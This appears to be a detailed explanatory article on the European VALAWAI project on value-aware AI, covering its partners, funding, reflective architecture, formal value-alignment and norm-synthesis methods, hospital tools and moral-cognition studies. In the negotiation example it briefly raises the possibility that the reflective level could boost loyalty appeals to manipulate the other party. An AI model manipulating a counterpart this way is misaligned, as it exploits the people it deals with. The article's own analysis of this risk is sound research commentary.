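# The VALAWAI consortium: the institutions and researchers behind the European project on value-aware AI

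## The project, its six partners and the design they share

VALAWAI, short for Value-Aware Artificial Intelligence, is a European research project on AI systems that represent human values, act in line with them and use them to explain behaviour. The European Innovation Council (EIC), the European Union's funding body for high-risk technology, funds it with a grant of about €3.9 million. The Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (IIIA) near Barcelona, part of the Spanish National Research Council (CSIC), coordinates the six partners under its director, Carles Sierra. The partners are building a software toolbox and testing it in social media, social robots and medical decision-making.

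The partners start from the complaint that users often treat existing AI systems as though they had intentions and a sense of right and wrong, when their makers built in neither. Training a system on carefully chosen data may improve its behaviour, but the consortium thinks this is not enough. It wants a system that can reflect on what it does and justify it in moral terms.

### Money, dates and partners

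The grant came from "Awareness Inside", a one-off call for proposals that the EIC opened in June 2021. The EIC challenged researchers to work out what awareness is and how to engineer it. *Awareness in robotics* (Della Santina, Hernandez Corbato and colleagues, 2024), a joint paper by members of the winning teams, describes eight projects, each with a rather different idea of awareness. One project uses the word almost as a synonym for consciousness, while another contrasts the two.

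The list of winners in the European Innovation Council's *EIC Pathfinder Challenges* gives VALAWAI 48 months and a recommended €3,927,059. The Council now puts its contribution at €3,926,432.26, and IIIA-CSIC's *Annual Report 2024* gives nearly the same total, €3,926,807.26. For the project's dates, IIIA-CSIC gives only the years, 2022 to 2026. The periodic report in *Value-Aware Artificial Intelligence*, on the EU's public research database CORDIS, says the second reporting period ran from 1 October 2023 to 31 March 2025. If the first period lasted a year, the project began on 1 October 2022 and its 48 months would end on 30 September 2026, but these dates are estimates. In July 2026 the Council still described VALAWAI as nearing its final phase, with the toolbox to consolidate and tests in real settings to carry out. That description fits an end in autumn 2026, but it would also fit an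 extension.

Hospital del Mar Research Institute's *European Support for Validating Artificial Intelligence Tools Sensitive to Human Values* (2022) puts the share for the institute and its hospital at nearly €950,000, about a quarter of the grant, which leaves roughly €3 million for the other five partners. The April 2022 announcement names every partner except Studio Stelluti and gives no reason for the omission. VALAWAI's *Acknowledgements*, the source of the division of labour below, lists Studio Stelluti with its own task.

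| Partner | Country | Role | Lead researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIIA-CSIC | Spain | Coordination, medical protocols, shared toolbox | Carles Sierra, Nardine Osman |
| Hospital del Mar Research Institute | Spain | Model of moral cognition, behavioural and brain studies, medical protocols | Òscar Vilarroya, Clara Pretus |
| Italian Institute of Technology | Italy | Experiments on how people respond to robots | Agnieszka Wykowska, Serena Marchesi |
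| Ghent University | Belgium | Social robots | Tony Belpaeme |
| Sony Europe BV | Netherlands (the work takes place at Sony CSL in Paris) | Social media, measures of value awareness | Giulio Prevedello, Pietro Gravino |
| Studio Stelluti | Belgium | Dissemination and possible uses of the results | Luc Steels |

### Luc Steels and Studio Stelluti

Sierra runs the project, but Luc Steels wrote the proposal and brought the partners together, according to DeepSync's *Conscious Machines?*, a profile of Steels. He recalls in it that finding partners was the easy part and that most of the effort went into documents, negotiation and evaluation.

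Steels, who has worked in AI since the early 1970s, takes part in VALAWAI as a member of Studio Stelluti in Brussels. He founded the Sony Computer Science Laboratory (Sony CSL) in Paris in 1996, but Sony CSL is a separate partner in VALAWAI and names Prevedello as its coordinator for the project. Steels became known for "language games" among robots. In a typical game, two robots look at the same scene. One picks out an object and produces a word for it, inventing one if necessary, and the other guesses which object the word stands for. Both robots strengthen the link between word and object after a success and weaken it after a failure. Over many games, a whole population of robots settles on a common vocabulary that no programmer wrote.

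An earlier EU project, MUHAI (Meaning and Understanding in Human-centric AI), overlapped with VALAWAI. Steels was MUHAI's scientific director and worked on it from Venice International University, which led the project's work on communication and ethics. VALAWAI continues MUHAI's focus on meaning and adds a moral side to it.

Studio Stelluti's task is to make the project's results known. This work includes the proceedings of a 2023 workshop on engineering values into AI, which Steels and Osman edited. The workshop was held alongside the European Conference on AI in Kraków. The most visible part of the work was a robot installation at the 2025 Venice Biennale. It drew on *Society of Mind*, Marvin Minsky's theory that a mind is a collection of interacting agents. Each humanoid robot contained several software agents that perceived, acted and communicated. DeepSync quotes Steels's description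 of the installation as "partly a science experiment, partly an art installation" and puts its audience in the hundreds of thousands, a figure that is so far better documented than the experiment.

### Knowing a norm and breaking it

A good deal of the project's basic vocabulary comes from *Values, Norms and AI* (Steels, 2024), the opening paper of the workshop volume. Steels begins with the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for explaining and predicting something's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs, goals and intentions. People take this stance towards one another and often towards their pets. Someone who takes the moral stance also assumes that the agent follows certain norms, and that those norms reflect values. For example, a patient takes the moral stance when they expect a surgeon to ask for consent out of respect for the patient's right to decide.

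In VALAWAI a value is a preference over states of the world. Sierra's 2026 chapter *Máquinas que saben lo que importa*, the fullest account of the project's design, uses gender equality as an example. Someone who holds this value prefers a world in which women and men earn the same for the same work to one in which they do not. A norm is a rule about what agents may, must or must not do, such as "pay the same wage for the same work".

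This definition makes values computable, since a program can compare two states and report which is preferable under a given value. It fits some moral convictions better than others. Someone who thinks lying is wrong whatever the consequences does not obviously have a preference about outcomes. One way round this is to include the actions that led to a state in its description, as Sierra (2025) does in the conference keynote *Machines that now what matters*. Steels defines values more loosely, as abstract principles that guide judgement.

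Norms are prominent here because IIIA-CSIC has a background in research on multi-agent systems. A multi-agent system is a set of autonomous programs, and sometimes people, that interact in a shared environment. Sierra expects future society to be one enormous system of this kind. He argues that nobody can guarantee how each autonomous member will behave, but designers can give the whole community rules, with penalties for unacceptable conduct and incentives for desirable conduct.

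Steels draws values, norms and outcomes as the corners of a triangle. Values shape norms, which reflect them, and norms influence outcomes, which may or may not satisfy them. Values also influence outcomes directly, because norms never cover every case. A norm or an outcome is value-aligned if it fits the values well, and an outcome is norm-aligned if it follows the norms. Steels uses YouTube as an example of a bad fit. Its rules against recommending pornography to children reflect a value that nearly everyone shares, but the platform had not managed to enforce them, so the outcome was aligned with neither the norm nor the value.

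Steels calls a system norm-aware or value-aware if it has an explicit, formal representation of the norms or values that govern its own behaviour or the behaviour it expects of users. He gives the example of someone who knows that one should not go through a red light, but is in a hurry, sees no cars coming and goes anyway. That person is norm-aware but not norm-aligned. A car that brakes at every red light only because its training rewarded braking would be aligned but not aware.

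So awareness in Steels's sense does not guarantee good behaviour. The consortium's definition of value-aware AI is more demanding. The system must identify and understand a person's value system, abide by it, and explain its own and others' behaviour in terms of it. The requirement to abide by those values makes alignment part of the definition. The explicit representation of values mostly adds the ability to explain. For example, a user blocked by a social media platform could learn which rule their post broke and which value that rule protects. Della Santina and colleagues compare this with firefighters, who form a picture of the building, the people inside and the burning materials, use it to choose a course of action, and can explain their choice afterwards.

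### How the architecture works

Sierra distinguishes two ways of getting values into a machine. In value-sensitive design, engineers work from a list of values while they design and test the system, and redesign it when the setting changes. VALAWAI prefers value embedding, in which the system has a representation of the values while it runs and uses it to adapt to new situations.

The partners share a design called the Reflective Global Neuronal Workspace (RGNW). It is based on the global neuronal workspace, a theory of conscious access. According to the theory, many specialised processes run in parallel outside consciousness, and information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely enough for the other processes to use it. Sierra also credits Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast and slow thinking, and Rodney Brooks's work on robots that react to the world through layers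 of simple controllers.

The RGNW has three levels. At C0, the reactive level, some modules quickly process sensor data and pass partial results upwards, while others carry out actions. A C0 module might, for example, scan posts for hate speech as they appear. At C1, the deliberative level, modules combine these results in a more symbolic form, work out what the system could do and send decisions back down to C0. C2, the reflective level, holds the representation of the values. It checks information about activity at C0 and C1 against these values and can issue norms for C1 to follow.

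C2 can also switch connections on or off, or redirect them, both among the C1 modules and between C1 and C0. Suppose one C1 module drafts replies to a user, another checks text for private information, and drafts normally go straight to the user. If the conversation turns to someone's health, C2 could send every draft through the checker first. That would change the reply the user receives without changing either module's code. All the modules run at the same time, so C2 can change connections in the middle of a task. Whatever C0 then does in the world produces new data for the next round.

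Sierra gives a longer example, in which a university and a company negotiate a research contract. The university's software agent holds two values, open access to knowledge and academic independence. The company keeps insisting on confidentiality clauses, so C1 infers that it values intellectual property. (Attributing mental states to others is called theory of mind.) C2 detects the conflict with open access and identifies innovation as a broader value that both sides share. It then adjusts the C1 modules that generate proposals, so that they look for offers that satisfy the university's values and give some weight to the company's, even at a modest financial cost. The agent proposes to keep the results confidential for twelve months and then publish them.

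This is an illustration, not an experiment, and it also shows how the design could go wrong. Sierra suggests that if the other party responds well to appeals to loyalty, C2 could boost the modules that stress long-term commitment. Both a considerate negotiator and a manipulative one would do that, and manipulation by robots is among the harms the EU funded the project to address. The outcome depends on which values are in C2 and who put them there.

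Sierra contrasts the RGNW with current generative systems, in which one learning algorithm, trained on huge amounts of data, largely determines what the system does. The project's own robot uses large language models, which weakens the contrast. In such a system, people can read the values in C2 but cannot read the language model's reasoning in the same way. Sierra leaves learning from the consequences of actions to future work.

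Sierra writes that the three applications validate the framework, but the chapter does not compare a system with C2 to the same system without it. That comparison would show whether the reflective level is useful. The periodic report in CORDIS, which runs to March 2025, makes the more modest claim that the consortium had defined the model, produced first tools and begun collecting data for the three applications.

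### Awareness without consciousness

VALAWAI counts a system as aware of something, in a given context, if the system has access to a representation of the thing, the representation is coherent, and it can be expressed in terms people understand. For Sierra, coherent means sound and free of serious ambiguity. Sierra assigns access and expressibility to the flow of data through the RGNW, and coherence to C2's control over the connections. The last assignment is the hardest to follow, because changing the connections can keep a bad proposal from going further but does not remove a contradiction from the system's representation of fairness.

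Access is the easiest of the three to measure. The Sony team's method, in the slides of Prevedello, Gravino and colleagues (2025), in *VALAWAI*, starts from the fact that engineers already know which components of an AI system have connections to which. The open question is whether a connection makes any difference. Say that component Y receives input from X and from Z. The conditional mutual information is

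I(X; Y | Z) = H(Y | Z) − H(Y | X, Z),

where H stands for uncertainty. It measures how much X reveals about Y to someone who already knows Z. A result of zero means that X contributes nothing new, either because Y ignores it or because Z already carries the same information. The researchers can repeat the calculation for every connection and so map where information has an effect. The map will not reveal whether the information is about values, nor whether the system has understood them correctly.

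The same slides contain the formula "Alignment < awareness < consciousness". It makes sense as a ranking of how much each notion requires of a system's inner workings, but not as a claim that each notion includes the one before it, because Steels's hurried driver has awareness without alignment.

The project's texts describe the top level of the design differently. The official objective, in CORDIS's *Value-aware AI for human moral decisions*, calls for a component that performs "the same function as human moral consciousness", and one of the project's two scientific pillars is "an architecture for consciousness". Sierra's chapter claims only awareness. He uses "consciousness" to mean subjective experience, such as the redness of a rose or the pain of a wound, which the project does not try to build. The two texts are closer than they sound, because the objective concerns a function (acquiring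 values, judging actions by them and recognising the values of users) that a machine might perform without feeling anything.

Sierra goes further and argues that AI will not become conscious in the way living things are. Today's systems, he writes, have no experiences or interests of their own, so switching one off raises no ethical problem. This claim is much stronger than the project needs, because the RGNW can work whether or not Sierra is right. He acknowledges that neuroscientists and philosophers have dozens of competing definitions of consciousness, and that some other criteria for moral standing, such as rationality or social relationships, would leave the status of advanced AI open to debate.

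### Who writes the values down

Somebody has to choose a machine's explicit values and put them into a form it can use. Steels thinks the biggest danger of value-aware AI may be an increase in technocratic control. He points out that values suit a particular community at a particular time and can persist after conditions have changed. Parliaments deliberately leave laws somewhat vague so that courts can apply them flexibly and deal with unusual cases. A programmer who turns a norm into code has to decide much of what a legislator would leave open.

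Steels and Sierra answer that AI systems already run on values, but hidden ones. The systems' owners can change these values at will, and new training data can shift them without anyone noticing, with none of the public scrutiny that a law receives. People can at least inspect and debate explicit values. Sierra adds that engineers in Silicon Valley should not settle such questions alone, and that the people who use a system or are affected by it should have a say.

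This answers the charge of secrecy well, but the charge of technocracy less well, because being able to read a rule doesn't give people a say in it. In Sierra's keynote, the human designer decides what a value means in the program, and two designers could define "fairness" quite differently. Sierra says that how communities might help shape and revise a system's values is still an open research problem.

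Steels concluded in 2024 that researchers should "refrain from too hastily introducing value-aware AI in real world settings" until they know how to keep such systems flexible and how to protect privacy and self-determination. A year later, a DeepSync profile reported that hospitals were already using VALAWAI prototypes to support decisions. In it, Steels stresses that the tools help doctors weigh their options and do not replace them.

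## IIIA-CSIC: from rules for software agents to computable values

IIIA-CSIC supplies most of VALAWAI's formal theory of values. The theory grew out of the older problem of how to govern programs that somebody else wrote. Carles Sierra, Pablo Noriega and Juan A. Rodríguez-Aguilar worked on this problem for years before the project began, and Rodríguez-Aguilar later studied how a community can choose rules that fit its values. Nardine Osman works on how to represent values. Nieves Montes and Sierra developed a way to search for rules that promote a given value. Manel Rodriguez-Soto is first author on the group's medical papers.

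### Governing programs from the outside

When all the bidders in an online auction are programs, each may belong to a different owner, and the auction house cannot inspect or change their code. *Communicating open systems* (d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues, 2012) argues that designers can build such a system as an electronic institution, a software environment that structures and enforces the rules by which agents interact. Noriega, Rodríguez-Aguilar and Sierra co-wrote the paper.

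The designers divide the activity into scenes, such as registration, bidding and payment. For each scene they specify the roles, how many agents may play each role, which messages those agents may send at each point, and when they may enter or leave. Each outside agent communicates through a governor, a program that belongs to the institution and passes on only the messages that the rules allow at that moment. If a bid arrives after the auction has closed, the governor withholds it. Blocking messages cannot enforce every rule. Software may be unable to make a winning bidder pay, for example, but it can detect a missed payment and impose a penalty.

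In his 2026 chapter, Sierra describes C2, the reflective level of VALAWAI's architecture, as a personal electronic institution inside a single agent. Its design goals are the values, and it governs through norms derived from them. C2 applies these norms by opening and closing connections between modules, much as a governor passes on or withholds a message. It can also check whether the norms still fit the values, and adapt them.

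The comparison works best when the modules are opaque. An auction house needs rules because it cannot inspect the bidding programs, and engineers have a similar problem with large language models, even their own. The comparison is weaker on consent, because the owners of bidding programs can read an auction's rules and stay away, whereas the people a value-aware agent affects may have had no part in choosing its values.

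### Scoring a norm against a value

An electronic institution enforces bad rules as reliably as good ones, so its designers need a way to tell them apart. In *Value alignment*, Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021) proposed a score for how well a norm fits a value. Sierra and colleagues had presented the work at a workshop in 2019, before VALAWAI existed.

They describe the world as a set of states, a set of actions, and the transitions by which actions lead from one state to another. A norm changes the transitions. Without income tax, receiving a salary increases a worker's money by the full amount. Under a 20% tax, the same action leads to a state in which the worker has gained only 80% of it. The score is the average preference over all the steps that can occur under the norm:

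Algn(n, v, α) = Σₚ Σᵢ Prf(p[i], p[i+1]) / Σₚ L(p)

In this slightly simplified notation, n is the norm, v is the value, and α is the person or program whose preferences are used. Each path p is a sequence of states that can follow one another under the norm, and the sums over p cover all such paths. L(p) is the number of steps in path p, i runs from 1 to L(p), and p[i] is the state in which step i begins. Prf is a number between −1 and 1 for how much α, judging by v alone, prefers the second state to the first. The alignment, Algn, has the same range and is positive if the norm leads, on average, to states that α prefers. When there are too many paths to list, a computer samples some at random.

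In an invented example, three people hold 2, 4 and 6 units of money. A norm takes 50% from each, which raises 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 units, and gives everyone an equal share of 2. They now hold 3, 4 and 5. The Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, is 0 when everyone has the same amount. It is the sum of the absolute differences between all ordered pairs of people, divided by twice the mean times the square of the number of people. Before the tax the index is 16 / (2 × 4 × 9) = 0.22, and afterwards it is 8 / 72 = 0.11. If α values equality and Prf is the fall in the Gini index, the norm scores 0.11 for this single step, compared with 0 if there is no tax.

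A second round of the same tax leaves 3.5, 4 and 4.5, and the index falls by another 0.06. The average fall over the two steps is 0.08. The society is more equal than after one round, but the norm's score is lower because the formula measures the average improvement per step, and the second round had less inequality to remove.

The result depends on Prf, which somebody has to supply. Sierra and colleagues show this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, the two players gain 6 each if both cooperate and 3 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gains 9 and the other player gains nothing. They compared no tax, a flat tax of one third, and a progressive tax that takes nothing from a gain of 3, 3 from a gain of 6, and 5 from a gain of 9. They tried four definitions of "equality", simulating 20,000 ten-round games for each comparison.

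When a player who always cooperates faces an opponent who chooses at random, the progressive tax scores best if equality means that the two players' total gains should be close, but having no tax scores best if it means that the player's own gains should grow, however unequal the players' gains become. Few people would call the second definition equality, but the formula allows it. The calculation also treats all transitions as equally likely, which they are not in real behaviour.

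### Searching for the best norms

Montes and Sierra (2021), in *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, reversed the problem and had a computer search for the norms with the highest score, a task called norm synthesis. Their test case is an imaginary society of 200 agents who start with random amounts of wealth between 0 and 100. At each step the agents pay tax into a common fund, the fund grows by 5%, and the money goes back to them. Ten of the agents always try to evade the tax. Four norms set the tax rates, the way the fund is shared out, the chance of catching an evader and the size of the fine. The first two have a separate figure for each fifth of the population by wealth, so the computer has to choose twelve numbers.

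Montes and Sierra score only the final state of each run, so the norms' score does not drop if progress slows. The equality score is 1 − 2G, where G is the final Gini index. The fairness score is 2P − 1, where P is the proportion of evaders who end up in the poorest fifth. A genetic algorithm starts with random sets of twelve numbers and tests each set in 500 simulated runs of ten steps. It then combines the most successful sets into new ones and repeats the process.

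| | Norms optimised for equality | Norms optimised for fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Tax rates, poorest to richest fifth | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27% | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66% |
| Shares of the fund, poorest to richest fifth | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13% | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9% |
| Chance of catching an evader | 44% | 45% |
| Fine on top of the unpaid tax | 61% | 56% |
| Equality score | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Fairness score | −0.28 | 0.93 |

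To find out which norms do the work, Montes and Sierra use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among the members of a team. The credit for norm n is

φ(n) = Σ [k! (m − k − 1)! / m!] × [Algn(K with n) − Algn(K)]

where m is the number of norms, K is any combination of the other norms (including none of them), k is the number of norms in K, and the sum covers every K. Each term compares the alignment with and without norm n, and the factorials turn the sum into an average over all the orders in which one could introduce the norms. Removing a norm means resetting it to a neutral value, such as a tax rate of zero.

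For equality, the tax rates get a credit of 0.50 and the other three norms get almost none. For fairness, the credits are 0.46 for detection, 0.45 for redistribution, 0.41 for fines and 0.19 for the tax rates. *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2022) proves that these credits add up to the improvement over a society without norms. The equality credits total 0.62. The starting society has a Gini index of about one third and therefore an equality score of about 0.33, and adding 0.62 gives the 0.95 in the table.

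The same starting point casts doubt on Montes and Sierra's conclusion, which Sierra repeated in his 2025 keynote, that pursuing equality harms fairness while pursuing fairness helps equality to some extent. At the start, only about one evader in five is in the poorest fifth, which gives a fairness score of about −0.6. The norms for equality raise it to −0.28, a gain of 0.32. The norms for fairness raise the equality score from 0.33 to 0.60, a gain of 0.27. The two gains are about the same size, and the reported asymmetry comes from where zero falls on each scale.

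The formula for fairness has a more serious problem. The norms that score best on it push evaders down by taxing the upper groups so heavily that most honest agents end up in the lower half of the original wealth range. The norms for equality let some evaders become much richer than the average honest agent, which the fairness score does not directly measure. Both results are optimal under the definitions, but many people would consider neither fair.

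The 2022 paper also looks for norms that serve both values at once. The best set scores 0.66 on a combined measure and relies on a higher fine of 77%, which only evaders pay. *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* (2023) extends the search to up to five values and to agents whose values differ, again in toy tax scenarios.

Rodríguez-Aguilar studies how to choose which norms a society should enact from a list of existing ones. *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2018), which Rodríguez-Aguilar and Rodriguez-Soto co-wrote, bases the choice on how people rank their values and how strongly each norm promotes them. *Value-aligned norm selection* (Serramia Amoros, 2021), a doctoral thesis that Rodríguez-Aguilar co-supervised, offers both quantitative and qualitative methods for making the choice. Montes and Sierra object that this approach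 takes a norm's support for a value as given instead of measuring it by the norm's consequences. Their simulations measure those consequences, but only in a model of society that others could dispute.

Osman has also worked with Thiago Freitas dos Santos and Marco Schorlemmer on detecting norm violations in online communities, using vandalism on Wikipedia as a test case.

### One value with several meanings

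Montes, Osman and colleagues (2023), in *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, criticise earlier research for treating values as labels attached to actions or states. A program that labels an action "fair" cannot tell whether an unfamiliar action is also fair. Osman and d'Inverno (2023), in *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, propose a taxonomy that connects value labels to things a program can check.

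Their example comes from uHelp, an app developed at IIIA-CSIC for finding help with everyday tasks, such as borrowing chairs for a party. A community of single mothers understood fairness as balanced give and take, because they wanted to avoid members who asked for help but never offered it. That definition did not suit a second community, in which volunteers supported older people. Nobody minded that the older people mostly asked for help without volunteering, and fairness meant dividing the work evenly among the volunteers.

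In the taxonomy, "fairness" is at the top, with these two interpretations below it. At the bottom are properties that a program can test, such as the ratio of a member's requests to their offers. Each item has an importance ranging from −1, for something the community opposes, to 1. An item's importance is the average of those of the items directly below it. A new community can keep the taxonomy and change the numbers, giving zero to whatever is irrelevant.

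To score a community's behaviour, the program multiplies the importance of each property by the degree to which the behaviour satisfies it, adds up the results and divides by the number of properties. In Osman and d'Inverno's example, two properties with importances 1 and 0.5 are satisfied to degrees 0.5 and 0.9, so the alignment is (0.5 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.475. Behaviour that fully satisfied both properties would score only 0.75, because the program divides by the number of properties and not by their total importance. Scores are therefore hard to compare between communities with different priorities.

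The paper's definition of balanced give and take is reversed. As printed, it requires the ratio of requests to offers to be greater than 1, and the score rises with the ratio. The members who ask most and offer least would count as the fairest, which is the opposite of what the single mothers wanted. This presumably accidental error shows how easily people can misstate a value when they turn it into code. It also shows why an explicit definition is useful, since anyone who reads the formula can find the mistake.

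### Doctors and the value compass

Noriega and Plaza, of IIIA-CSIC, see making value alignment work in practice as a distinct problem. The institute's main attempt to do this in VALAWAI is a collaboration with doctors at Hospital del Mar in Barcelona. It uses four established principles of medical ethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (not doing harm), autonomy (respecting the patient's own decisions) and justice (distributing benefits and burdens fairly).

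Osman (2025) explains in *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems* that the researchers are compiling patient cases, each of which describes a patient's state, an action and the patient's state afterwards. Doctors mark whether the action promotes, demotes or does not affect each of the four principles. If an operation prolonged the life of a patient who had refused it, a doctor might mark the operation as promoting beneficence and demoting autonomy.

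An evolutionary algorithm then searches for formulas that define the value and reproduce the doctors' answers. The search in the tax game worked on the same general principle, but there Montes and Sierra wrote the formula for fairness and searched for norms.

The last step is to assess whole medical protocols, in which one decision leads to another. The team does this with a multi-objective Markov decision process. In a Markov decision process, each action taken in a given state earns a reward and leads to various next states with known probabilities. The multi-objective version keeps a separate reward for each principle, so a protocol receives four expected totals. If one protocol is better for beneficence and another for autonomy, someone still has to decide which principle matters more.

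The details come from two 2024 papers led by Rodriguez-Soto, which Osman cites, one on value awareness in medicine and the other on the design of the study with doctors. Osman describes the study as ongoing and doesn't give the number of doctors or cases. In a 2026 chapter, Sierra calls the resulting tool a "value compass" and says it was developed at Hospital del Mar and a second Barcelona hospital, Sant Pau. Sierra doesn't give figures either, or compare doctors' decisions with and without the compass.

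DeepSync reported that hospitals were already using prototypes, which may well be true if it means that doctors were trying one out. Osman's and Sierra's accounts suggest that a method and a tool exist, but they contain no evidence on how closely the formulas match doctors' judgements or whether the tool improves care.

Sierra's chapter is also unclear about what the compass shows a doctor. In one passage, the compass shows how far each option respects or violates the four principles. In another, C2 blocks connections so that only actions consistent with the principles are suggested to the doctor. A doctor can disagree with an option's poor score for autonomy only if the option is shown. Steels's assurance that the tools help doctors weigh their options fits the first design much better than the second.

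### Whose meaning goes into the formula

Whoever writes such a formula decides what the value means, which again raises the charge of technocratic control. Montes and Sierra say that their approach gives the system designer "complete control on the meaning of values".

Osman replies that the meaning of a value depends on context, and that researchers should learn it from the people concerned, either by asking them or by observing their behaviour. Income inequality alone has many competing formulas, including the Gini index, the Palma ratio and the Theil index. On this view, researchers would be mistaken to choose one without consulting those people, and the doctors' annotations help them avoid doing so.

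This is a good but incomplete reply, because the designers still make many of the choices. They decide which facts about a patient go into a case and which formulas the algorithm can consider. In the hospital work, the researchers also took the four principles from the institution, as Osman and d'Inverno acknowledge, and did not ask doctors which values mattered to them. If doctors disagree, a single best-fitting formula can hide the disagreement. Researchers can combine different people's values with a utilitarian method, which maximises overall satisfaction, or an egalitarian one, which favours fairness between individuals, but choosing between them is a moral decision.

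The bigger difficulty is that the people concerned include patients, but the formula for autonomy, the patient's right to decide, will reflect what doctors think respects that right. Starting with doctors' views is sensible because they will use the tool, but patients who have refused a treatment might annotate the same cases differently. Having both groups annotate them would show how much this matters.

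Osman's work with firefighters moves even further from learning values from the people concerned. Fire departments define their own values, which vary from place to place, and the simulations are meant to bring trainees' values closer to those of their department. This may be reasonable training for an emergency service.

Sierra's keynote has a better model of participation. On 29 May 1435, 84 irrigators in the Horta of Valencia approved formal rules for sharing water, some of which they had long followed. They elected their own officials, watched one another's use of water and settled disputes at weekly meetings. They could also change a rule when it stopped working. Sierra takes the example from research on self-governing communities and wants value engineering to help people govern themselves in this way. Being able to change rules matters for software too. *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems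 toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) points out that members come and go and their values change, so any fit between values and norms is temporary. The uHelp taxonomy allows for such revisions. A medical formula fitted once to one group of doctors would also need to be revised.

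## Hospital del Mar and Sony CSL Paris: moral judgement and public debate

IIIA-CSIC's alignment score is an average over everything that can happen under a norm, so a norm can score well even if it leads to bad results in a few cases. Researchers at Hospital del Mar in Barcelona work from a different view of morality, in which anyone affected by an action may object to it and the size of the majority does not matter. Sony CSL Paris studies social media, where people often argue in moral terms, and builds software to detect the moral concerns they raise.

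### Political devotion and misinformation

Òscar Vilarroya leads the Hospital del Mar team, which is part of a brain-imaging research group. He runs its VALAWAI research with Clara Pretus of the Autonomous University of Barcelona. In a 2023 job notice, *Borsa de currículums vitae per a posició predoctoral*, the hospital's research institute announced behavioural experiments and brain scans to find out how the project's tools affect people. Luis Marcos-Vidal, who works on both brain connectivity and moral reasoning, is first author of the team's main theoretical papers.

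Pretus had earlier studied extremism and the "will to fight" among supporters of Salafi-jihadist groups. Cultural distance made their motives hard to guess, and the Spanish far right was more familiar, Pretus told Dolan (2023) in *Neuroimaging study provides insight into misinformation sharing among politically devoted conservatives*. This research draws on the concepts of sacred values, which people refuse to trade for money or other benefits, and identity fusion, a visceral feeling of oneness with a group or leader. Pretus and Vilarroya call the combination political devotion.

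In *The role of political devotion in sharing partisan misinformation* (Pretus, Harris and colleagues, 2023), the team asked whether devotion explains why people spread false political claims. The study had 1,609 participants in Spain and the United States, plus 36 in a brain-imaging experiment.

In the first experiment, Spanish far-right and centre-right voters rated how likely they were to share misinformation in posts that looked like real tweets and criticised the government. Some posts concerned sacred values (immigration, nationalism and the family), and others concerned roads, foreign affairs or waste management. Far-right voters were more likely to share the posts, especially those on sacred values. The researchers also tested three interventions: Twitter's label for disputed claims, a question about whether the post was true, and a prompt to think about how posts attract attention.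 None of them significantly reduced sharing in either group.

In the second experiment, the researchers recruited Americans who had voted for Donald Trump twice and showed the Twitter label to half of them. The label reduced sharing slightly among Republicans in general but had no effect on those who felt fused with Trump. Across the experiments, sacred values predicted sharing even after the researchers accounted for how familiar and prominent an issue was and how strongly people felt about it.

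The 36 people in the scanner supported Vox, a Spanish far-right party. Posts about sacred values produced more activity in brain regions associated with inferring what other people think and following social norms. Pretus concludes that people share such posts partly to show that they belong to the group. The behavioural results support this better than the scans do, because the same regions are active in many other tasks. Pretus also acknowledges that the scanning experiment had no control group, so the response may be common to partisans of every kind. All three experiments measured what people said they would share, which may differ from what they share online.

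If the conclusion is right, a tool that only tells users a post is false will work worst on the people who spread the most falsehoods. In *The Misleading count*, Pretus, Vilarroya and colleagues therefore tested a social signal that shows how many people consider a post misleading. Contrary to their expectations, the signal worked better on polarising issues than on others in one experiment, although the difference was barely significant (p = 0.046). They found no sign that fusion with a party or leader weakened the effect.

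### Whose objections count

The team's model of moral judgement draws on contractualism, particularly the theory of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in which an action is permissible if one can justify it to others by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. *Moral agents as relational systems* (Marcos-Vidal, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) presents the resulting contract-based model of moral cognition. Two of the paper's co-authors are from the Italian Institute of Technology.

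An agent that follows the model works out whom a possible action would affect and which norms it would break. It estimates how much each of these people cares about each broken norm. It uses these estimates to judge whether the action is acceptable, and it can explain its reasons to the people affected. Their feedback lets the agent add new norms and revise its estimates for different social groups and kinds of relationship.

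Suppose a household robot could vacuum at seven in the morning. Four of the five people in the house want a clean floor before work, but the fifth has just come home from a night shift. A utilitarian program might add up the four small gains and start cleaning, while a contract-based one would check whether the noise could be justified to the person trying to sleep.

*Modelling Moral Decision-Making in a Contractualist Artificial Agent* (Dalmasso, Marcos-Vidal and Pretus, 2025) describes a working contractualist agent for a cleaning robot called Sweepy. Sweepy starts with predefined norms and adapts them to its users' feedback. In tests with simulated users, it learned to adjust its actions in several scenarios. These tests show that the learning procedure works, but not whether real users would find the robot's decisions fair. Satisfying users also differs from justifying actions to everyone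 affected, since a robot could learn to please its owner while disadvantaging a guest.

The newest version, in *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026), replaces norms with values and is stricter about which objections count. Following Scanlon, it requires a valid objection to be personal, individual and generic. A personal objection concerns someone's interests. An individual objection is one that people make on their own behalf, without appealing to total welfare. A generic objection is one that anyone in the same position could make, so one person's quirk is not enough.

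In their worked example, one person, here called Ana, has secretly smoked a cigarette. A home assistant has this information and must decide whether to tell Ana's partner, Ben, who is now talking to it. For each person, the program assigns a weight to each value according to how strongly the information bears on it, and drops any weight below 2.

- For Ana, privacy has a weight of 3. She is the owner of the information and not its receiver, so she has a valid objection to disclosure.
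- For Ben, autonomy has a weight of 2, because knowing would help him make better-informed choices. He is the receiver, so he has a valid argument for disclosure.
- For Ben, privacy has a weight of 1, which is too low to count.

Ana's objection has a weight of 3 and Ben's argument a weight of 2, so the assistant keeps the secret. If Ana had consented to disclosure, a further rule would cancel her objection and Ben's argument would win. The facts (who owns the information, who receives it, who consented) are fixed in advance, so only the moral weights are open to dispute.

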